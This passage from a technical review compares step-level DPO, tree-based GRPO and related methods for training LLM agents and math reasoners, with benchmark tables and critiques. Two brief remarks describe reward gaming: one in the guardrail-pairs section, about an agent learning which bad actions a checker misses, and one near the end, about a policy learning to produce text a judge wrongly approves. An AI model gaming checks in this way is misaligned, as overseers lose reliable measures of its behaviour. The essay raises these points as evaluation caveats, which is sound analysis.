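In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for the actions in failed runs where a different choice would have led to success. They start the search with a stronger model's suggestions, whereas *GPO* looked for critical steps in mathematics by estimating advantages.

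The agent, an 8-billion-parameter model called CK-Pro-8B, first attempts research tasks that involve web searches, files and tools. At each step of a failed run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions, then grades them and the original action from 0 to 1 against a rubric that covers code correctness, relevance and use of earlier results. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.

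The program tests each high-scoring alternative by substituting it for the original action and letting the agent finish the task. If the final answer is right, the alternative becomes the preferred action and the original the dispreferred one. Because the agent itself completes the run, the procedure excludes clever actions that the agent can't follow up.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 103 text questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 100 tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. All rows start from the same agent.

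| Training | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 35.9 | 23 |
| Then DPO on whole runs (ETO) | 38.9 | 22 |
| Then DPO at every step, labelled by the grader | 38.9 | 25 |
| Then DPO on steps from successful and failed runs (IPR) | 44.6 | 24 |
| Then DPO on verified critical steps | 49.5 | 29 |

The gain over supervised training is 14 questions on GAIA, about two standard errors if we treat the two results as coming from separate sets of questions. The lead over IPR is only five questions, and the gain on XBench is six tasks. Li and colleagues base each result on three runs, which reduces noise from the live web but doesn't add new questions to the tests.

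Verification seems to matter more than the grader's selection. Training on 4,126 pairs without verification reached 43.6% on GAIA, while training on the 671 pairs that passed verification reached 49.5%. Li and colleagues also report that their method needs supervision at only 16% of the steps in a run. However, that figure matches the share of pairs that passed verification (671 of 4,126), which is not a share of steps.

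Skipping the grader and testing alternatives at every step produced 1,967 pairs that passed verification and an accuracy of 48.5%. The grader's filter therefore removes about two thirds of the apparent flips. The grader may miss many steps that matter, but some of the extra flips may be luck, because the procedure doesn't rerun the original action.

Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time from some point, whichever action it takes there. If the program tries five alternatives, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$, and the step then counts as critical even though the choice of action made no difference. The original action had only one attempt, and the program selected the run because that attempt failed. A fairer test would run the original action as often as the alternatives and keep the pair only if an alternative did clearly better. According to the paper,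 the verification runs used about 27 million of the 168 million extra tokens per round, so this control would increase the extra tokens by roughly a sixth.

Even a lucky pair may be useful for training, because Claude wrote the preferred action and graded it well above the original. Li and colleagues tested different sources for the two actions. Pairing Claude's successes with the agent's failures gave the best result, 49.5%, compared with 46.6% when Claude supplied both actions and 42.7% when the agent did. In mathematics, Lai and colleagues had found a small advantage for corrections the model wrote itself. The order may be reversed here because the tasks are harder and the agent seldom finds a good alternative itself, or because Li and colleagues checked that the agent could continue from Claude's action.

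The method also works with teachers other than Claude. On GAIA's easiest questions, the agent's accuracy rose from 46.2% to 61.5% with Claude, 56.4% with the open model Qwen3-235B and 53.8% with GPT-4.1. Changing the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.60 lowered accuracy on the full set by one point. Li and colleagues call this setting tighter and report fewer candidates, but both changes should let more steps through, so either the description or the count is probably wrong.

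### The expert's action against the model's own

Verification requires running the environment many times. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids this by using recorded expert runs and never executing the alternative actions. At each point in a recording, the current model generates four possible next actions. A program discards any it can't parse and any that match the expert's action, meaning they call the same tool with the same arguments after normalisation. Of those left, the action the model gives the highest probability becomes the dispreferred one in the pair, and the expert's action is the preferred one.

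Both actions in a pair follow the same recorded text, and the dispreferred action is one the model might have taken. The program repeats the sampling in each of five rounds so that the mistakes reflect the model's current behavior.

Because agent actions vary so much in length, Chen and Yuille replace $\beta$ with

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a_w|,|a_l|)}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an action and $\beta = 0.008$. The coefficient is 0.004 when the longer action has 4 tokens and 0.0008 when it has 100. Unlike averaging each action over its own tokens, this scaling applies one coefficient to both sides, so the prefix still cancels. It limits the influence of long actions on training, but within a pair the longer action still has more terms in its sum.

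A second term, with a weight of 0.5, trains the model to imitate the expert's action. The training data also includes each decision in several formats, with tools renamed or calls written differently, so the model can't learn the preference from formatting alone. Both actions in a pair always use the same format.

The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, averaged over three training runs. StableToolBench tests tool calls, τ-bench retail has the agent serve a simulated customer, and Mind2Web tests single actions on recorded websites.

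| Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Imitation in several formats | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

The second row is the fairer baseline, since Agentic-DPO uses the same variety of formats. Agentic-DPO's gain over it is small on StableToolBench and large on the other two benchmarks. GRPO, which needs live runs, reached 40.0% on τ-bench, too close to Agentic-DPO's 41.4% to separate the two methods. Overlap between training and test tasks could inflate every τ-bench score, since Chen and Yuille trained on released retail runs and tested on the released retail tasks without describing any separation between them. All the methods had the same training runs, so an overlap wouldn't by itself favour Agentic-DPO.

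It is less clear that the preference loss produced these gains. In an ablation on a 2-billion-parameter model, preference training without the imitation term gave 72.5% accuracy on StableToolBench, below the 83.4% from imitation in several formats. Likelihood displacement could explain this drop.

The imitation term is far stronger than the preference term at first. In the formulas as printed, a 25-token action starts with a factor of 0.5 on the imitation term and 0.0008 on the preference term, although the imitation term weakens as the expert's action becomes likely. The algorithm applies both terms only where the model's output differs from the expert's, so part of the benefit could come from extra imitation at those points. Continuing imitation there without the preference loss would test this.

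### Is a different action a worse one?

Chen and Yuille treat every action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. This is reasonable when only one action is correct, such as entering the address a customer has just given. It is harder to defend for a web search, where many queries find the same page, or when an agent can look up a customer's account before or after their order.

Choosing the model's most probable alternative makes this worse. Suppose that at one step the model takes the expert's action with probability 0.5, an equally good action with probability 0.3, and one of several mistakes with a total probability of 0.2. The good alternative appears in at least one of four samples 76% of the time, and the program picks it whenever it appears because it is more likely than any single mistake. Steps where all four samples match the expert yield no pair, so 81% of the resulting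 pairs penalise an action as good as the expert's.

The paper's theoretical argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the expert always takes one particular action at each point. The benchmarks may not show the damage either. Mind2Web consists of fixed recordings, and the paper's appendix refers to exact-match scoring, which would count a valid alternative as wrong at test time too. The τ-bench result is more reassuring because that benchmark measures success over a whole conversation. Learning one expert's routine may help there even if the labels wrongly mark other valid routines as worse, since a small model can do well by following one that works reliably.

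ISLA's pairs have the same problem in mathematics. With an agent, a trainer can sometimes check whether the rejected action also leads to success by executing it in a sandbox and finishing the task. If it does, there is no clear reason to make the model less likely to take that action.

### Keeping several successful branches

Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) runs this check and changes the loss to use successful alternatives. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from a successful run by a 122-billion-parameter expert model. They restore the task to up to five points along that run and have the expert propose up to three other actions at each. The expert then finishes the task once after each action, and they label the branch a success or a failure based on the result.

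A success paired with a failure goes into the ordinary DPO loss. For two successful actions $u$ and $v$, the target is a definite ratio of probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(u\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(v\mid h)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the training target is the original ratio, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is equal probabilities. Ko and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$, so if the reference model gives two successful actions probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, the target ratio falls from 4 to 2. This target is finite, whereas a fixed label that names one of the two actions as the winner sets no finite target.

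If two successful actions have the same score, DPO's closed-form solution keeps the original ratio of their probabilities. But training on pairs of successes and failures doesn't guarantee that ratio, because the loss can approach zero however the policy divides probability among the successes. Updates to shared parameters can then concentrate the probability on one success.

Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for three environments. BabyAI involves moving around a grid and handling objects, BabaIsAI is a puzzle game with changeable rules, and WebShop simulates online shopping. Each cell gives the success rate, then the number of distinct successful routes as a share of all attempts, both in percent.

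| Training | BabyAI | BabaIsAI | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 82 / 49 | 90 / 43 | 26 / 17 |
| Then DPO | 84 / 43 | 94 / 38 | 26 / 12 |
| Then DDO | 92 / 52 | 99 / 47 | 36 / 22 |

DPO reduced the variety of successful routes in all three environments, while DDO increased it. Both used the same branches, so the difference comes from the loss. The WebShop results are weak evidence because the success rates come from 50 shopping sessions and the route counts from only three sessions, with 20 attempts at each.

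Building DPO's pairs from restored states instead of separate runs also raised success from 76% to 84% on BabyAI and from 78% to 94% on BabaIsAI. Separate runs usually diverge early. When Ko and colleagues paired such runs at their first difference, 79% of the pairs branched in the first fifth of the run. With restored states, more than half branched at the midpoint or later.

Ko and colleagues also tested whether variety helps after a disruption. They took successful BabyAI runs, replaced one action with a different valid one, and let the same model continue. DDO recovered in 75.2% of cases and DPO in 69.7%. With at most 30 runs on each of four tasks, the difference is about seven runs, which is too few to settle the question.

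Raising the sampling temperature is an easier way to get variety. At a temperature of 1.5, DPO's average share of distinct routes rose from 31% to 39%, close to DDO's 40%, while its success rate fell only from 68% to 67%. DDO's clearer advantage is therefore its average success rate of 76%.

DDO's labels also depend on the expert, a much larger model that finishes each branch, so a route counts as successful if the expert can complete it. Some of the routes that DDO preserves may be ones the small model can't follow. The verified critical steps don't have this weakness.

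### Pairs from a checker's verdicts

Companies that run agents may already have a source of labels. Many use a *guardrail*, a program that passes or fails each action. Verma describes how to turn these verdicts into pairs for an agent that fills in web forms. Each log entry contains the action, the verdict, the goal, the page's address and a hash of the page, which is a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. Verma's method groups entries with the same address, hash and goal, then pairs every passing action in a group with every failing one. In one example, an agent sets a priority field to "Low" when the goal calls for "High", and the guardrail fails that step.

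Pairing every pass with every failure on the same page uses existing logs and needs no extra runs. But a page with 20 passes and 10 failures yields 200 pairs, so popular pages can dominate the dataset unless the trainer limits them.

Verma's account usefully describes a working procedure, but it is weak evidence that the procedure improves agents. It comes from one practitioner, and the chapter on these pairs gives no success rates before and after training. Its one figure, a loss of about 6.5% in success from pairing whole runs, comes from work on another method, TGPO. In the build plan, this stage ends once the checker passes more actions than before, but an agent that has learned which bad actions the checker misses would also meet that test. The later sandbox tests of task success are a better safeguard.

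### When are two states the same?

These methods differ in how they make sure that both actions start from the same state.

| Way of matching | What has to agree | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a saved state | Everything in the environment | Many real systems can't save or restore their full state |
| Replaying the recorded actions | The actions so far | Chance or a changed website leads somewhere else |
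| Comparing hashes | The content included in the hash | Hidden differences remain, and a new date or advertisement prevents a true match |
| Grouping by similarity | The observations, approximately | A small difference in the text may change the right action |

Restoring the full state gives the cleanest comparison. Ko and colleagues limit their claims to environments that allow this, excluding those with random or hidden dynamics or irreversible effects outside the system. Agentic-DPO doesn't need to restore the state because it never executes the second action, but this also means it can't test whether that action would have worked.

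Grouping observations by similarity finds more matches than hashing them. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a reinforcement learning method, groups structured observations by exact match and free text by similarity. It compares only the current observations, not the histories that led to them. In STAPO, a false match distorts the average against which training measures an action, but each action stays with its own history. A preference pair built this way can do more harm, because it may attach an action to a history in which no one judged it.

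In this invented example of a false match, an agent has to buy one blue mug from a shop whose product page doesn't show the contents of the basket. In the first run, the basket is empty and the agent opens the product description, which is harmless and passes. In the second, the mug is already in the basket and the agent clicks "Add to basket", which fails because the customer would get two mugs. The address, hash and goal are the same in both runs, so the program pairs the two actions and marks opening the description as preferred.

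Each verdict was right in its own run, but the pair teaches the agent to avoid adding the mug, even when the basket is empty. After enough pairs like this, the agent may keep reading product pages and never buy anything. A more accurate checker wouldn't help, because the error comes from how the steps were paired.

Adding the basket's contents to both the matching key and the prompt would fix this case. Adding them only to the key wouldn't be enough, because the prompt would lack the information that determines when the preference applies. Verma builds the shared prompt from a screenshot, the page's structure and the goal, so the prompt omits any information found only in the history.

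Trainers can also look for identical actions with opposite verdicts in the same group. If "Add to basket" passes in one run and fails in another, either the checker is inconsistent or the states differ in a way that the key leaves out. Such pairs have no effect on DPO training, but trainers can use them to find groups to inspect.

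## Do step-level pairs beat whole-answer preferences and reinforcement learning?

A fair test would change only the unit of comparison and keep the starting model, the problems, the source of the labels and the amount of sampling the same. Published comparisons rarely do this. Even in Lai and colleagues' test with equal numbers of pairs, only Step-DPO had the location of the first error. The table shows how well three other studies matched their conditions. In all three, the competing methods use the same starting models and problems.

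| Comparison | Source of the labels | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| *Full-Step-DPO* against Step-DPO | A self-trained scorer against GPT-4 or people | Up to 16 pairs per problem against about one |
| TPO, the method of Liao and colleagues, against DPO on the same ranked lists | ChatGPT's scores for both | All pairs from ten answers against nine pairs |
| Step-DPO against whole-answer DPO in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | A scorer for steps against right/wrong labels for solutions | The same 450 problems, but different pairs |

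### Weighting every step

*Full-Step-DPO* trains on pairs of complete solutions but gives each step its own weight. The weights come from a scorer trained on 32 sampled solutions per problem, with every step labelled 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A correct opening step therefore gets a 0 whenever the solution fails later. But similar steps occur in many solutions, so the scorer can learn roughly how often such a step leads to a right answer. Adding more rollouts per step changed accuracy by only about one point when the scorer picked the best of 15 answers.

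The researchers then paired the four highest-scoring correct solutions with the four lowest-scoring incorrect ones. In a preferred solution, a step with score $r_i$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},$$

and in a dispreferred solution $-\gamma$ replaces $\gamma$, so that low-scoring steps count most. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, so one step can count at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as much as another. In a wrong ten-step solution with one step scored 0 and nine scored 1, the faulty step gets 15% of the weight. Equal weights would give it 10%, and Step-DPO would put the whole loss on it. The method is therefore much closer to whole-answer DPO than its name suggests.

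The researchers state that the loss becomes ordinary DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero. In that limit, however, the printed formula gives each of the $K$ steps a weight of $1/K$, not the weight of 1 used in DPO. This is a form of length normalisation, so a shared opening cancels only if the two solutions have the same number of steps.

The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent.

| Starting model | Before | Whole-answer DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
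|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, fine-tuned | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

The collapse of Qwen2-7B under whole-answer DPO looks like a failed training run rather than a property of whole-answer preferences, since Lai and colleagues measured a slight gain when they trained the same model with the same method. *Full-Step-DPO* set $\beta$ to 0.05, an eighth of the value Lai and colleagues used for this model. If its DPO baseline also used 0.05, the log-ratio gap could have grown much further before the gradient faded.

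The comparison with Step-DPO is more informative. Full-Step-DPO scored higher for all four models on MATH, GSM8K and two harder test sets. But on MATH it led by only 0.3 points for DeepSeekMath and 0.5 for Qwen2, where the baselines were models trained and released by Lai and colleagues. It led by 1.6 and 3.2 points for the other two models, where the *Full-Step-DPO* researchers ran Step-DPO themselves. The extra pairs may also explain part of the lead. The best evidence that the weights themselves help is a test on MetaMath-Mistral, in which an intermediate $\gamma$ gave higher accuracy than very low or very high values.

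These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By early 2025, Guan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 89.4% of MATH with search, so a one-point gain for a model that solves half the problems is weak evidence about current systems.

### Ranking ten answers

Liao and colleagues took a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem in Lai and colleagues' dataset and had Qwen2-7B-Instruct write eight more, starting from intermediate steps of the correct one. ChatGPT scored all ten, with the correct solution as a reference. TPO then trains on every pair in the list whose scores differ. If $v_i$ is an answer's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\tau(i)$ its current rank by implicit reward, the pair's logistic loss has the weight

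$$\lambda_{ij} = \big|2^{v_i} - 2^{v_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(i))} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(j))}\right|.$$

For the same difference in score, the pair at ranks 1 and 2 counts about 30 times as much as the pair at ranks 9 and 10. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 69.5 |
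| DPO | 50.9 | 71.9 |
| DPO, best answer in each list against the other nine | 53.3 | 72.7 |
| TPO | 54.4 | 73.4 |

Giving DPO more pairs from the same lists closed two thirds of its gap to TPO for Qwen2 and about half for DeepSeekMath. Little of the remaining gap comes from how TPO handles steps. TPO also weights steps by their similarity, but removing this weighting lowered scores by only 0.4 and 0.3 points, a small effect that repeated runs confirmed. The results therefore support training on more alternatives per problem rather than comparing smaller pieces of text.

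Outside mathematics, both methods lowered Qwen2-7B's score on the HumanEval programming test, from 75.0% to 68.3% with DPO and to 65.9% with TPO.

### Step-DPO as a baseline

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* introduces CU-DPO. The model solves each problem under eight prompts, each asking for a different strategy, such as working backwards or verifying the result. A language model scores the solutions from 0 to 1. Training first favours the best strategy over the other seven, then better executions of the same strategy over worse ones.

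The researchers ran Step-DPO for comparison, with step labels from a reward model trained on rollouts. These are the results in percent for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model:

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Whole-answer DPO | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

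Step-DPO beat whole-answer DPO on every test in the table, and also with Qwen3 and Llama-3.1. But each test has 150 problems, so the leads of 0.7 to 1.5 points in the table amount to one or two problems. They are smaller than the standard error of a single accuracy near 50%, which is about 4 points.

The figures also conflict with the described test. The paper presents the scores before training as single deterministic runs, but a score of 64.2% is impossible out of 150, since 96 right answers give 64.0% and 97 give 64.7%. Either the test sets or the scoring must differ from the description.

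CU-DPO's larger gains support the idea that choosing a good strategy matters more than carrying it out without errors. On the 263 problems where the choice of strategy mattered most, CU-DPO added 10.4 points and Step-DPO added 2.1. On the other 187, CU-DPO added 6.2 and Step-DPO added 3.8. All 450 were training problems, so the gains may partly reflect memorisation.

A step-level pair that branches at the first step can compare two strategies, such as adding the numbers from 1 to 31 one at a time and using the formula. The researchers conclude that step-level pairs carry no information about which strategy to choose, which is true of their pairs because all the solutions came from the same step-by-step prompt.

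### Group-relative optimisation

Reinforcement learning on checked answers, now the usual way to train reasoning, does without a fixed set of pairs. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the current policy writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program checks each final answer. If $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

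If one of four answers is right, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap on the size of each change and a KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. The policy then generates new answers and the process repeats. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no signal.

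PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how well a partial answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves computation. But it gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it does not solve the credit problem.

### Comparing branches of a tree

One remedy is to let the sampled answers share prefixes. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this for agents that answer questions with a search engine. Their method, Tree-GRPO, starts with $M$ separate runs, picks $N$ random points in each, and generates a new continuation from every point. A fork falls halfway through a run on average, so this produces $M(N+1)$ runs with about the compute of $M(1+N/2)$ separate ones. With $M = N = 2$, six runs take about as much compute as four separate ones.

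The method then gives each run the sum of two advantages. One compares the run with the others in its own tree, and the other compares it with the runs in all the trees.

Take a tree of three runs. Run A succeeds. Run B leaves it after step 1 and fails, and run C leaves it after step 2 and succeeds. Within the tree, A and C each get an advantage of 0.71 and B gets −1.41. Adding these up for each piece of text shows what the update does:

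| Text | Runs that contain it | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A, B, C | 0 |
| Step 2 of run A | A, C | +1.41 |
| Run B after step 1 | B | −1.41 |
| Run A after step 2 | A | +0.71 |
| Run C after step 2 | C | +0.71 |

The terms for step 1 cancel, as those for a shared prefix do in DPO, but the cancellation is exact only for runs of equal length because the objective divides each run's terms by its length. At the first fork, the update favours the branch that led to success. At the second fork, both continuations succeeded, so a preference method would have no preference to train on. Tree-GRPO makes both more likely because it compares them with the average for the whole tree.

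Other methods compare branches more locally. *TreeAdv* (2026) describes two of them. TreeRPO normalises rewards among the siblings at each step, which would give zero at the second fork. TreeRL estimates the advantage of a step from the results of all answers that descend from it. *TreeAdv* itself passes the advantages of finished answers back to the segments they share.

STAPO, by Qi and colleagues, groups agents' actions by state, so it never has to restart a run in the middle, but the starting point no longer cancels exactly. Ji and colleagues can restart runs easily because their agent's only tool is a search engine.

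### Is this the same as step-level preference learning?

Ji and colleagues claim that the within-tree part of their method has the same gradient structure as step-level DPO. Their proof assumes that whatever follows a prefix is either a win, with probability $p$, or a loss, with probability $1-p$. Both gradients then have the form

$$w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p - \nabla_\theta \log(1-p)\big],$$

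and only the weight $w$ differs.

The algebra is correct, but the result follows mainly from the assumption that a single number $p$ describes everything the policy can do. Under that assumption, any method that favours winning must increase $p$. For the reinforcement learning version, $w = p(1-p)$, and the expression multiplies out to $\nabla_\theta\, p$, the ordinary gradient of the chance of success. GRPO without trees has the same form under this assumption, so the result does not depend on the tree.

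The agreement ends when there are more than two continuations. Return to the prefix with three possible steps, which have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and suppose that only the preferred step leads to success. If each step has its own adjustable score, step-level DPO moves the three scores in proportion to $(1, -1, 0)$. The gradient of the chance of success is

$$0.4 \times (0.6,\, -0.4,\, -0.2) = (0.24,\, -0.16,\, -0.08).$$

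Reinforcement learning therefore also lowers the probability of the third step, which isn't in the pair and so doesn't affect the DPO loss. The likelihood displacement in the earlier example lowered the DPO loss, but here the same shift cuts the chance of success from 40% to 30%. That is a worse policy under the reinforcement learning objective, and new samples would soon include the third step and its failures.

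The weights also lead to different behaviour. The proof leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Including it changes the weight from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The DPO column below shows values at the start of training with $\beta = 0.4$.

| Chance of success after the prefix | Weight in the proof | Weight with GRPO's division | Weight in step-level DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
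| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The columns have different scales, so only the pattern within each column matters. Reinforcement learning concentrates on prefixes where the outcome is uncertain. DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, even if the model finds the preferred step only once in 50 attempts. That helps if someone has already found the rare success, but it also gives full weight to pairs that teach the model almost nothing new.

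The experimental results in the table show how much the within-tree comparison contributes. They give Qwen2.5-3B's average percentage of exact answers on four sets of questions that take several searches. Each column allows the same amount of sampling per question, measured in complete runs.

| Training | Cost of 4 runs | Cost of 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on separate runs | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| Trees, comparison across all trees only | 33.8 | 33.4 |
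| Trees, comparison within each tree only | training collapsed | 34.6 |
| Trees, both comparisons | 36.8 | 36.4 |

The within-tree comparison, which resembles step-level preference learning, failed on its own when each tree had only three runs. Added to the comparison across trees, it raised the average by 3.0 points in both columns. Much of this gain comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without Bamboogle, the within-tree comparison adds 1.8 and 1.3 points, while the extra runs from sharing prefixes add about 2.5. The budgets are also equal only for sampling. In the left-hand column, the trees provide six runs to train on and GRPO provides four.

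Tree-GRPO's advantage was largest where ordinary GRPO barely taught the model to search. With a budget equivalent to two runs per question, Tree-GRPO scored 31.6% and GRPO scored 14.9%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with a budget equivalent to four runs, the scores were 37.8% and 36.4%.

### Step-level DPO against reinforcement learning

Ji and colleagues mainly compare forms of reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether step-level DPO would have done as well. Xiong and colleagues, Chen and Yuille, and *GPO* tested both DPO and reinforcement learning. In their results already given, DPO on single steps or from critical steps scored within 1.5 points of reinforcement learning.

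Liao and colleagues also report that TPO surpassed reinforcement learning in many cases. They base this on DeepSeekMath-7B, which averaged 73.4% with TPO, while the version its developers trained with reinforcement learning averaged 73.1%. But the two models learned from different data, and the TPO model learned from ChatGPT's scores.

None of these comparisons gives the methods equal compute, and the difference can be large. Xiong and colleagues' step-level method used 64 rollouts to label one problem. With the same number, GRPO could sample eight groups of eight complete answers to that problem and update the policy after each group. The imbalance is reversed for Agentic-DPO, because it needs no live runs.

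### Where pairs remain useful

Pairs have a clear advantage when the data already exist. GRPO learns from answers that the current policy has just generated, so it can't directly use a company's old logs. A preference loss can use them, as in Verma's method for web forms, and Agentic-DPO extends this to expert recordings that contain no failures.

Step-level pairs also suit environments where each run is slow or expensive. Ji and colleagues note that sampling takes most of the training time for agents and that search services can charge for every call. A trainer can reuse a stored pair for several passes, or check it once and share it, as Lai and colleagues did with their 10,000 pairs. However, the pairs gradually stop matching the mistakes the model makes.

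When no program can check the result, as with many proofs and open-ended questions, a judge can still pick the better of two steps. Reinforcement learning can use a judge too, but over many rounds of training the policy can learn to produce text that the judge wrongly approves. If the pairs are collected in advance, the policy still learns the judge's biases, but it can't discover new weaknesses in the judge during training.

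Microsoft's Phi-4 report gives the most detailed account so far of a developer using step-level pairs at large scale. Microsoft used single-token pairs in addition to whole-answer pairs.
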